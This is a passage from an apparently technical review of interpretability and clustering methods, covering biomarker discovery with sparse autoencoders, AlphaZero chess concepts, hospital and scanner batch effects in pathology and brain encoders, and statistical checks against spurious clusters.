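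*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* (2026) examines which amino acids help nanobodies, small antibodies used in research and medicine, withstand heat. Features linked to high melting temperatures responded to several known stabilising elements, and also to amino acids that nobody had characterised in this role. The study presents these amino acids as candidates, which researchers could test by changing them one at a time and measuring the melting temperature.

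### A possible blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Blood contains short fragments of DNA from cells that have died. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a non-multimodal model called Pleiades on DNA sequences and on methylation, a chemical modification that affects which genes are active. A classifier built on the model's embeddings could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples, but the company did not know what information the classifier was using. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies investigated this.

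Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the last layer of Pleiades without using the diagnoses, then estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's decisions. About nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. This was unexpected because earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and used fragment lengths to detect cancer, but had not systematically examined fragment lengths in Alzheimer's.

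The next step did not depend on the model's activations. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept 11 that consistently distinguished patients from healthy people in a study of 81 people, and used them in a simple classifier. They then tested it on 25 people from another study, and built similar classifiers from previously known kinds of evidence for comparison:

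| Evidence used | AUROC in the second study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length generalises better than the other kinds of evidence. With only 25 people, the intervals overlap too much to establish this. Fragment length did better than chance, but its true performance could be too low for a useful test. The full classifier did no better than chance at detecting Parkinson's disease, so it does not seem to respond to brain diseases in general.

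Fragment length may also reflect something other than the disease, such as how the studies collected their samples. The researchers reduced this risk by ranking the regions by fragment length within each person and using the ranks instead of the lengths, but they acknowledge that it remains. Goodfire says experiments to validate the biomarkers are under way.

This is the clearest example here of a feature leading to a hypothesis about nature that was new to specialists. As with the news headlines, the SAE suggested the hypothesis but was not used to test it.

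### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

It is hard to prove that a pattern is unknown to every expert. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to test this, using DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. Its network takes only the board position as input, so it is not multimodal.

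When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activations along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones, and looked for directions that separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept. They needed no human labels for this, and they used two filters to choose the concepts worth teaching:

1. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to learn the concept from example positions, which showed that it was teachable.
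2. The concept had to fit the activations from AlphaZero's own games better than those from human games, which suggested that it was new to people.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's answers to some of these positions and then tried new ones based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions.

This tests novelty more directly than the other cases do. If a grandmaster already knew a concept, studying examples of it should make little difference. With four players and few positions, though, some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect unusual moves. The grandmasters may also have learned a different concept from the one the direction represented.

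AlphaZero plays chess better than any person, so the researchers could treat its moves as the correct answers. No encoder's clusters can be treated as correct for sepsis or wing markings, so teaching doctors the clusters would show only that doctors can learn them.

### How many findings have been confirmed

The table lists the nine main cases. A case counts as confirmed here only if the pattern held up in data from new subjects or in an experiment.

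| Case | Multimodal encoder | Method | Outside check | Sense in which people had missed it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain concepts | Yes | Modified DBSCAN | Earlier brain studies | Mostly absent from the labels, a few possibly unknown | No |
| Sepsis groups | Yes | K-means | Deaths in the same hospital | Absent from the labels, drug response possibly unknown | No |
| Cancer types in HONeYBEE | Yes, joined afterwards | Classification and similarity search | Known cancer types | None, since the types were known labels | No |
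| Lung tissue | No | Leiden | Patients from another hospital | Mostly uncatalogued | Yes |
| Cells that escaped a knockout | No | Feature search in rounds | One expert, 124 cells | Absent from the labels | No |
| Protein motif | No | SAE | Another database | Absent from the labels | No |
| Nanobody stability | No | SAE | Known stabilising elements | Possibly unknown | No |
| DNA fragment length | No | SAE | 25 people from another study | Possibly unknown | Partly |
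| Chess concepts | No | Directions that separate good and bad play | Experiment with four grandmasters | Probably unknown | Yes, on a small scale |

Three of the nine have some form of confirmation, and none of those used a multimodal encoder. Only the DNA fragments involve a possibly unknown pattern in nature, and the evidence for it comes from 25 people.

There are too few cases to show that multimodal encoders are worse at finding patterns, and the three multimodal studies did not run the experiments that could have confirmed something new. Outside science, multimodal encoders have had at least one success, when VisDiff found picture frames in Stable Diffusion's output. A short computer program was enough to confirm that, whereas a claim about a drug or a brain area needs a trial or new scans.

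## Clusters that reflect hospitals, scanners and data sources

A batch effect is a difference between groups of data that comes from where or how people collected the data. Two laboratories may dye the same tissue slightly different shades of pink, and two scanners may compress the same picture differently. Such differences are often the strongest pattern in a collection, so an algorithm that groups images by similarity may sort them by hospital.

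### How the source gets into the activations

Pathologists dye thin slices of tissue with haematoxylin and eosin to make the cells visible. The shades depend on the laboratory's procedure, and the scanner also affects the image's colour balance and sharpness. Every tile from a slide has much the same tint, whereas only a few may contain a tumour. Image encoders typically learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture or by telling pictures apart, and the tint helps with both. Captions may strengthen the effect in a multimodal encoder, because if one hospital's reports share certain phrases, recognising that hospital's images makes it easier to match them to the right text.

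A classifier trained with labels can learn to ignore the tint if the tint doesn't help predict the label. K-means has no labels and splits the data along the directions that vary most. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, it separated images from texts. It will likewise separate two hospitals if their embeddings lie further apart than those of tumours and healthy tissue, even when tumours can be identified perfectly from the embeddings. This is probably also how the clusters of Alamy and Shutterstock photographs formed.

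### Text printed on chest X-rays

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the same fault in encoders, which can represent two images as similar for the wrong reason.

They simulated the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of patients were scarce, by merging two collections. One came from a hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and dated from 1992 to 2015, so none of its 2,597 X-rays showed COVID. The other, hosted on GitHub, came from many sources and had 342 X-rays with COVID and 193 without. The researchers embedded them all with PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions, and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings. Balanced accuracy is the average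 of the accuracies on X-rays with and without COVID:

| Test X-rays | Balanced accuracy | COVID-free X-rays classified as COVID |
|---|---|---|
| Both collections | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub only | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier made no mistakes on the NIH X-rays, so every false positive came from GitHub. The test set had only 25 COVID-free X-rays from GitHub, which makes the 40% figure uncertain, but the overall score is clearly misleading. A rule that ignored the lungs and classified every GitHub X-ray as COVID and every NIH X-ray as COVID-free would have a balanced accuracy of 82% on the whole test set and 50% on the GitHub X-rays alone.

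To find out why PubMedCLIP's embeddings of two X-rays were similar, Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which explains a single number in a network's output. LRP divides that number among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. BiLRP explains the dot product of two embeddings, Φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*′), by applying LRP to each coordinate *k* of both and combining the results:

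$$\text{BiLRP}=\sum_k \text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\otimes\text{LRP}\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying the share of each part of the first image by the share of each part of the second. Suppose a coordinate is 5 for one X-ray, with 4 from printed text and 1 from the lungs, and 4 for another, with 3 from text and 1 from the lungs. This coordinate adds 5 × 4 = 20 to the dot product. Of that, 12 comes from the text in both images, 7 from text in one and lungs in the other, and only 1 from the lungs in both.

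For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP traced the similarity to text printed on both images. Ordinary LRP showed that the classifier's evidence against COVID lay mainly in the upper right corner, where the NIH X-rays have their annotations. COVID-free X-rays from GitHub have different annotations, which explains why the classifier often misclassified them as COVID-positive.

BiLRP works without labels for which collection each image came from. A two-dimensional map of the embeddings also showed groups that followed the source more than the disease, but the researchers could see this only because they had coloured the points by source. BiLRP is less suited to detecting a tint, because a tint covers the whole image and the resulting map could look much like one for two tissues that really are similar.

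### Trucks, fish and factory parts

Kauffmann and colleagues then tested general-purpose encoders on ImageNet photographs of eight kinds of truck. Pictures of garbage trucks sometimes have a logo in the lower left corner, so the researchers added a similar logo to every test picture. They also tested 16 kinds of fish. Anglers often pose with certain species, so the researchers kept only the photographs that included people and rebalanced the species. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images alone, by matching altered copies of the same picture. The supervised network learned from ImageNet's labels. These are the classification accuracies, in percent:

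| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP had the best accuracy on ordinary trucks but lost 4.5 points when every truck had a logo. In more than half of its errors on those pictures, it classified the truck as a garbage truck, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. On a map of the embeddings, only CLIP separated trucks with the logo from trucks without it, so the logo would also have affected clustering.

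The researchers fixed this by switching off the units in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. With 10 units off, accuracy was 85.0% with or without logos. With 20 off, it fell to 81.2% in both cases, so the correction also removed useful information.

Another of their experiments shows that a batch effect can arise without any encoder. They detected faulty factory products by comparing the pixels of each picture with those of faultless examples. The method missed 4% of the defects. When they switched to better software for shrinking the pictures, the method missed 26%, because it had relied partly on fine noise that the new software smoothed away. Blurring all the pictures beforehand solved the problem. Two archives resized with different software could separate into clusters for the same reason.

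### Whether the training method is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come "less from the data and more from inductive biases", meaning the tendencies built into a model and its training. CLIP is trained to match images to captions, and writing or a recognisable face often helps with that. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of the same photograph. A person in the middle appears in most crops, but a logo in the corner often doesn't.

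The comparison only partly supports this. All four networks have the same basic architecture, so architecture can't explain the difference. But only CLIP learned from captioned web images, so its response to logos could come from its data as much as from its loss. Training CLIP and SimCLR on the same images would separate the two explanations.

The fish test is fairer because the standard versions of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were trained on ImageNet, like the supervised network. On photographs with people, SimCLR lost 3.6 points, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 and the supervised network lost 2.0. These results fit the claim, but the supervised network did even worse on photographs without people (81.9%), so the subsets may also differ in difficulty.

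PubMedCLIP's training method may explain why it represents the text printed on the X-rays at all. The false positives also depended on the data, because one collection contained no COVID cases and had its own style of annotation. Images can cluster by printed text only if the encoder represents the text and the text differs between images.

### The robustness index

Researchers have measured batch effects most thoroughly in pathology. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive. The tiles covered five types of cancer and came from five medical centres. For each tile, the researchers found the 50 most similar ones and computed a robustness index:

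$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts summed over all tiles. A value above 1 means that cancer type influences similarity more than the centre does. In January 2025, only Virchow2 was above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Maps of the embeddings generally showed clearer groups by centre than by cancer type, and for Phikon-v2 the separation by centre was almost perfect. When the nearest neighbours led to a wrong diagnosis with Phikon-v2, the closest misleading tile came from the same centre more than 95% of the time, where chance would give 20%.

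A later benchmark, PathoROB, changed the definition. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, give it as

$$\text{RI}=\frac{\sum_i \text{SO}_i}{\sum_i(\text{SO}_i+\text{OS}_i)}$$

Here $\text{SO}_i$ is the number of tile *i*'s neighbours with the same biological class but from another centre, and $\text{OS}_i$ is the number with another class but from the same centre. The index runs from 0 to 1. It excludes neighbours from the same slide and those that match tile *i* in both class and centre or in neither.

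The change makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that of a tile's 50 neighbours, 30 match in both class and centre, 5 only in class, 10 only in centre and 5 in neither. The old index is 35/40, or 0.88, which looks nearly balanced. The new one is 5/15, or 0.33. For the same set of neighbours, the new index is above 0.5 exactly when the old one is above 1.

### Current figures

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) reports the new index for ten encoders, averaged over three sets of tissue images. One set, Camelyon, contains lymph-node tiles with and without metastatic breast cancer from five Dutch hospitals.

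| Encoder | Old index, January 2025 | New index, July 2026 | New index on Camelyon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| GenBio-PathFM | – | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Eight of the ten averages on the new index are above 0.5, whereas one encoder in ten was above 1 on the old index. Much of this apparent progress must come from the different images and the different choice of neighbours, because UNI2-h was below 1 on the old index and is well above 0.5 on the new one without having changed. Newer encoders account for some of it, since GenBio-PathFM has the highest average.

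Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders on Camelyon and found index values from 0.01 to 0.84, with nine above 0.5. Two image–text encoders, CONCH and MUSK, scored 0.66 and 0.37. A general-purpose DINOv2 encoder scored 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. In all 20, a tile's nearest neighbours identified its hospital with a balanced accuracy of at least 91%, so even an encoder with a high index still represents the hospital.

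Grisi and colleagues also criticise the index itself. Depending on the encoder, only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon tiles had any neighbours that counted, so different encoders were in effect tested on different tiles. They propose a margin that exists for every tile:

$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{\text{OS}}-d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}}+d_{\text{SO}}}$$

where $d_{\text{SO}}$ and $d_{\text{OS}}$ are the average distances to the five nearest neighbours of each kind. It is negative when different tissue from the same hospital is closer than the same tissue from elsewhere. This was the case for about 13% of tiles with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L, the least robust encoder on this measure. CONCH had the same typical margin as Virchow2, but about 22% of its tiles had a margin of zero or less. An encoder that is robust on average can therefore still group some of a collection by hospital.

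### Clustering by hospital

Filiot and colleagues ran k-means on Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles, choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score. The clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 with the hospitals and 0.00 with the presence of cancer. Tiles from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model merged into a single cloud, while tiles from each of the other two hospitals formed their own, so the scanner probably mattered more than the hospital. An analyst who did not know where the tiles came from might have mistaken these well-separated clusters for new types of tissue.

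Training on captions does not reliably prevent this. In *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025) compared eight encoders on 621 slides of skin tumours from two Spanish hospitals with different scanners. They reduced each encoder's embeddings to two dimensions and calculated the silhouette with the hospitals as the clusters. Image–text encoders had both the highest value (PLIP, 0.69) and the lowest (KEEP, 0.03). CONCH was also among the lowest, and the researchers suggest that language helps an encoder to focus on biology. PLIP is an exception, which may be due to the quality of its training data, pairs of images and text posted on Twitter.

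*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more encouraging results from controlled experiments with soft-tissue tumours. Some encoders, including Virchow, performed well despite changes in stain and scanner, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. This is consistent with the k-means result, because the encoders' features were passed to classifiers trained with labels. A classifier can learn from labels to give the tint little weight, but k-means doesn't use labels.

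### Scanner sites in brain encoders

*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in BrainLM and SwiFT, two encoders for fMRI scans, neither of which is multimodal. In a collection of 760 young people scanned in nine groups, some of them with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a simple classifier used BrainLM's embeddings to identify the site with 94% accuracy and the diagnosis with 67% accuracy. Because 64% of the participants did not have ADHD, always answering "no" would identify the diagnosis almost as well.

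The only site with a Philips scanner was separate from the others on a map of the embeddings. So was one of three groups from Peking University, although all three had used identical scanners and settings. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the pattern. Knowing the scanner models would therefore not have been enough to predict every batch effect.

Tao and colleagues ran two further tests on SwiFT's embeddings from two of the sites. In the first, they took only healthy participants from one site and only participants with ADHD from the other, and a classifier distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy. But it also distinguished healthy participants at one site from healthy participants at the other with 100% accuracy, so differences between the sites could explain the first result. In the second, they combined everyone from both sites, and the accuracy for ADHD was only 61%, compared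 with 77% and 72% at the separate sites.

The full collection has a milder version of the same flaw. Two of the nine groups contain no one with ADHD, so a classifier that recognises those groups gets 148 diagnoses right without learning anything about the disorder. A cluster made up mostly of people from those groups would seem to represent healthy brains, even if it reflected only which group they came from.

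### Corrections when source and disease are linked

Some corrections change the images before encoding. Stain normalisation, for example, adjusts every slide to a common set of colours. It cannot undo differences in sharpness or compression, and it may remove colours that matter for diagnosis. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which tests encoders on prostate cancer, cites an evaluation of 20 encoders in which performance still dropped between hospitals even when stain normalisation was combined with a correction of the embeddings.

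Other corrections adjust the embeddings. The simplest subtracts each hospital's average embedding. ComBat, which comes from genetics, also equalises the spread of each coordinate. Leaving out the steps that make it more stable for small groups, it replaces a value *x* from site *s* with

$$x'=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{x-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation at that site, and μ and σ are those of the whole collection.

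Both methods assume that the sites would have the same average if they had collected their data in the same way. This is false when one hospital treats more of the sick patients. Suppose two hospitals supply equally many tiles, and a tumour adds 1 to some coordinate. If a share *p* of the first hospital's tiles and 1 − *p* of the second's contain tumours, subtracting each hospital's average shrinks the average difference between tumours and healthy tissue to 4*p*(1 − *p*):

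| Tiles with tumours, first and second hospital | Difference left after correction |
|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.75 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.36 |
| 100% and 0% | 0 |

In the 90% case, the first hospital's tumours end up at +0.1, closer to the second hospital's healthy tissue at −0.1 than to the second hospital's tumours at +0.9. In the last case, the difference between tumour and healthy tissue disappears completely. No calculation could recover it, because the data can't be used to separate the tumour's effect from the hospital's.

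If the diagnosis has been recorded, an analyst can include it in the calculation so that ComBat preserves the differences linked to it. This works only if some sites have both sick and healthy people, and it doesn't help with a pattern that nobody has recorded. These methods are therefore least suited to a search for unlabelled patterns, because an unknown subtype that is common at one hospital and rare at the others looks like a batch effect, and the correction will shrink it too.

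Removing whole directions from the embeddings has the same drawback. Suppose *u* is the unit vector that best separates the hospitals. Replacing each embedding *z* with *z* − (*z* · *u*)*u* removes its component along *u*. If the difference between sick and healthy people has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with *u*, this shrinks that difference to 60% of its original length.

Real collections often have this kind of overlap. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, each site code identifies one institution and one type of cancer, so subtracting each code's average would also remove the average differences between cancers. Similarly, all the COVID cases in the combined X-ray collection come from GitHub, so only the 193 COVID-free X-rays from GitHub can help separate the disease from the source.

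Tao and colleagues' results show that a correction can be hard to judge. After ComBat, a linear classifier identified the site from BrainLM's embeddings only 29% of the time, hardly better than always naming the largest site (28%). But a classifier that could draw curved boundaries was still right 64% of the time, which means the embeddings kept much of the site information in a form the linear classifier mostly missed. Accuracy in predicting the diagnosis stayed about the same.

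ComBat also reduced how well the embeddings predicted measured brain activity. The share of variation that BrainLM's embeddings explained fell from 0.29 to 0.12 for the strength of activity in each region, and from 0.18 to 0.004 for the links between regions. Tao and colleagues attribute the high original values to the scanners. Some of the loss could also be real biology, which their comparison cannot separate from scanner effects. The average age ranged from 9 at one site to 17 at another, and brains change between those ages.

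### Retraining on matched scans

Retraining can avoid this problem if the same tissue is available under different conditions. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* *(2026)* describes SPECTRA, which uses a public collection of 46 kinds of human tissue. The collection's creators stained neighbouring slices in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, making 91 versions of nearly the same slide. The tissue therefore cannot be correlated with the stain or the scanner.

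SPECTRA trains a small set of additional weights with a contrastive loss. At each step, it takes 900 locations under two conditions. It pulls together the two embeddings of the same location and pushes each embedding away from those of the other 899 locations under the other condition. All the candidates for a match have the same stain and scanner, so these don't help identify the right one.

The average robustness index rose for all seven encoders that the researchers tried. Phikon-v2 went from 0.47 to 0.84, and the highest value afterwards was 0.91. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the index to decide which version of each encoder to keep. A separate test measured how often the encoders could match a spot in the tissue to the same spot among 256 tiles from a different scanner, with at least one scanner or stain that was not used in training. Their success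 rates rose from between 75% and 98% to at least 99%, although the tissue itself had appeared in training. Most scores on medical tasks also improved. There were small drawbacks, including less reliable confidence estimates for several encoders and, on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas, slightly fewer nearest neighbours of the right class.

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv had similar success with their own method, which raised the average index of ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. As of September 2026, they had released two of the retrained encoders but not the details of the method. After retraining, k-means clusters of Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles had an adjusted Rand index of 0.67 with the presence of cancer and 0.01 with the hospitals. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining.

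Matched scans can correct only for what differs between them, so they cannot correct for some hospitals treating older patients or removing tissue at a later stage of disease. Brain scans are also harder to match, because the same volunteers would have to travel to every site, which is no longer possible for most existing archives.

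## Structure created by the analysis itself

Clustering and decomposition can also produce patterns that have no source in the data, unlike a scanner's tint, which is present in the images. K-means returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, and a sparse autoencoder returns a full list of features, whether or not the data contain any real structure. The output often looks tidy, and some of the usual checks do not detect the problem.

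### Testing on the data that made the clusters

Draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split them at zero, which is roughly where k-means with two clusters would split them. The positive numbers average about +0.8 and the negative ones about −0.8. A t-test divides this difference by the random variation expected in it:

$$t=\frac{0.8-(-0.8)}{0.6\sqrt{\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}}}\approx 13$$

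where 0.6 is the standard deviation within each half. A value above 2 usually counts as significant. If someone had chosen the groups without looking at the numbers, a value of 13 would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion tests. Here the split guaranteed a difference, although all the numbers come from one population. It also reduced the spread within each group from 1 to 0.6, which made *t* even larger.

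The silhouette coefficient does not reveal the mistake either. It averages about 0.55 for this split and 0.14 for the four sepsis groups. Silhouettes tend to be lower in high-dimensional data, so we can learn little about sepsis from the comparison, but it shows that a silhouette is hard to interpret without a null baseline.

Biologists often make this mistake when they cluster cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the clusters. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points in a plane, each with no groups. They divided each dataset into three clusters and used an ordinary test to check for a difference between two of them. The test produced far too many small p-values.

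Holding back half of the data does not solve this. Suppose the analyst finds the boundary with 50 of the numbers and uses it to divide the other 50. The held-back numbers above the boundary still average about +0.8 and those below it about −0.8, so *t* is still about 9. This happens because each held-back number is assigned to a group by its own value, even though it was not used to set the boundary.

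Comparing the groups on a variable that the algorithm never used is a fairer test, but a difference does not prove that the groups are separate. For example, the death rates in Liu and colleagues' sepsis groups would also differ if patients varied smoothly in severity and the algorithm divided that range into four.

### Selective inference

Selective inference corrects the p-value for the way the analyst chose the comparison. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two groups really have the same mean. The selective version considers only datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same clusters:

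$$p=\Pr\big(D\ge d\ \big|\ \text{the algorithm returns these clusters}\big)$$

Here *d* is the observed distance between the two centroids and *D* is the distance in a new dataset. To make this computable, Gao and colleagues hold everything else about the data fixed. They move the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centroids and work out the distances at which the algorithm still finds them.

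In the example, the distance is 1.6. If the standard deviation of 1 is known, the expected random variation in this distance is 0.2, so the result is 8 times as large and the ordinary p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵. But sliding the halves together by even a little pushes a number across the boundary. Suppose the same clusters come back only at distances of 1.58 or more. The selective p-value is then

$$p=\frac{\Pr(D\ge 1.6)}{\Pr(D\ge 1.58)}\approx 0.45$$

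which gives no reason to believe in two populations.

Well-separated clusters can move closer together before the clustering changes. Chen and Witten (2022) extended the method to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* and illustrated it with 30 points from three groups that really did differ. Two of the clusters were 4.37 apart, and k-means still found the same clusters when they were as close as 3.59. With ten points in each cluster, the selective p-value is about 2 in 10 million.

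Both methods assume that the points vary independently around their true means, with normally distributed errors of the same known size in every direction. CLIP embeddings fit these assumptions poorly because they all have length 1 and a few dimensions vary far more than the rest, so the p-values would be rough at best. The extra conditions also make real differences harder to detect. A small p-value shows only that two means differ, which would also be true if the two clusters were opposite ends of a smooth range.

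Analysts often want to know which measurement, such as one gene or one blood test, distinguishes two clusters. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapt the approach to one variable at a time.

### Checking the number of clusters

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie proposed in 2001, compares the data with a reference that has no clusters. Adding a cluster always lowers the k-means error *J*, even for noise. The gap measures how much lower the error is than in random reference data, usually points spread evenly over the same range:

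$$\text{Gap}(k)=\overline{\log J_{\text{ref}}(k)}-\log J(k)$$

The bar marks the average over many reference datasets. The analyst takes the smallest *k* whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after allowing for one standard error. In one dimension, going from one cluster to two has these effects:

| Data | Fall in *J* | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread reference | 75% | 0 |
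| One normal population | 64% | −0.37 |
| Two normal populations, six standard deviations apart | 90% | +0.92 |

The error falls by 64% for the single population, less than the 75% fall for evenly spread points, so the gap statistic correctly gives one cluster. The silhouette cannot give this answer because it needs at least two clusters to compare.

The choice of reference matters more with embeddings, because they can be denser in the middle or stretched in some directions without forming separate groups. Such embeddings will differ from an evenly spread cloud even though they contain no separate groups. A stricter reference is a set of random vectors with the same mean and the same correlations between dimensions as the real embeddings.

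Another common check is resampling, in which the analyst clusters several random subsets of the data and measures how well the results agree. Poor agreement is a reason to distrust the clusters, but good agreement does not show that they are separate. If k-means with two clusters is run on two samples of 1,000 numbers from the same normal distribution, it will put the boundary close to the mean both times. If each boundary is then used to split the same set of numbers, the two groupings will agree with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.9. Clusters from a long, continuous cloud of embeddings can be just as stable, because k-means keeps cutting across the cloud's longest direction. The index of 0.83 for the sepsis groups therefore shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the patients could still vary continuously.

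### Gaps in two-dimensional maps

Many of the maps in this field come from t-SNE or UMAP, which plot vectors with hundreds of dimensions in just two. A flat plot can't preserve all the distances between the vectors, so both methods are designed to keep near neighbours together, and they distort the larger distances.

t-SNE gives every vector roughly the same effective number of neighbours, set by a parameter called perplexity. It uses a shorter distance scale in crowded regions and a longer one in sparse regions, so tight and loose groups can end up the same size on the map. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes randomly chosen others apart. The link to the nearest neighbour always has full strength, however far away that neighbour is.

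UMAP can create islands from noise. In 512 dimensions, two random vectors whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 are typically about 32 apart. Among 1,000 such vectors, each one's nearest neighbour is still about 29 away, yet UMAP links the two as strongly as it would link two near-identical photographs. When UMAP then pushes points apart, empty space opens around those that happened to share links, especially when the analyst sets a small number of neighbours. The width of that space is a poor guide to distances in the original data.

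The maps that showed tissue grouped by hospital are more trustworthy, because neighbour counts in the full space gave the same result. An island that matches no recorded label lacks this support. Running HDBSCAN on the map's coordinates, which is common, increases the risk because the algorithm may find gaps that the map created. Before naming an island, an analyst should check whether its members are also closer to each other than to outsiders in the original space. Mapping random vectors with the same correlations as the real ones, and counting the islands that appear, also helps.

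### Sparse autoencoders that miss the true features

Reconstructing a large share of the variation can make an SAE's results seem trustworthy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right directions. They made artificial activations in 100 dimensions by adding together, on average, 20 of 3,200 known directions. Each SAE had 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, to match how the data were made.

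The four sparse autoencoder designs tested were TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns an activation threshold for each feature. When the true directions varied widely in how often they appeared, as properties in real data probably do, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. The directions they found were almost all among the most frequent.

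Making every direction equally common did not help the three weaker designs. They still explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true directions. An SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because there are many ways to choose 20 directions out of 3,200, and in a space of only 100 dimensions some combination will usually come close.

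### Trained features and partly random ones

Nobody knows the true directions in a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues used null baselines. They trained SAEs on language model activations while limiting what parts of each SAE could learn. One version had its feature directions fixed at random values. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could affect which inputs activate a feature only by adjusting its threshold. In a third, the feature directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

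The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features, trained on a middle layer of Google's language model Gemma 2. The second measure is how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, such as a language or a profession. The third is how well one fact about a subject can be changed without affecting others.

| Version | Variance explained | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
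|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random ones | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test had a language model predict, from a description of each feature, which of 100 passages would activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and the version with directions near random ones scored 0.87 or 0.88 (the paper gives both figures).

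That version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any target. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so there was plenty of room to learn. The versions with a truly random part did much worse at reconstruction and editing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Across all the models and layers tested, full training had a statistically significant advantage in all 30 comparisons for variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

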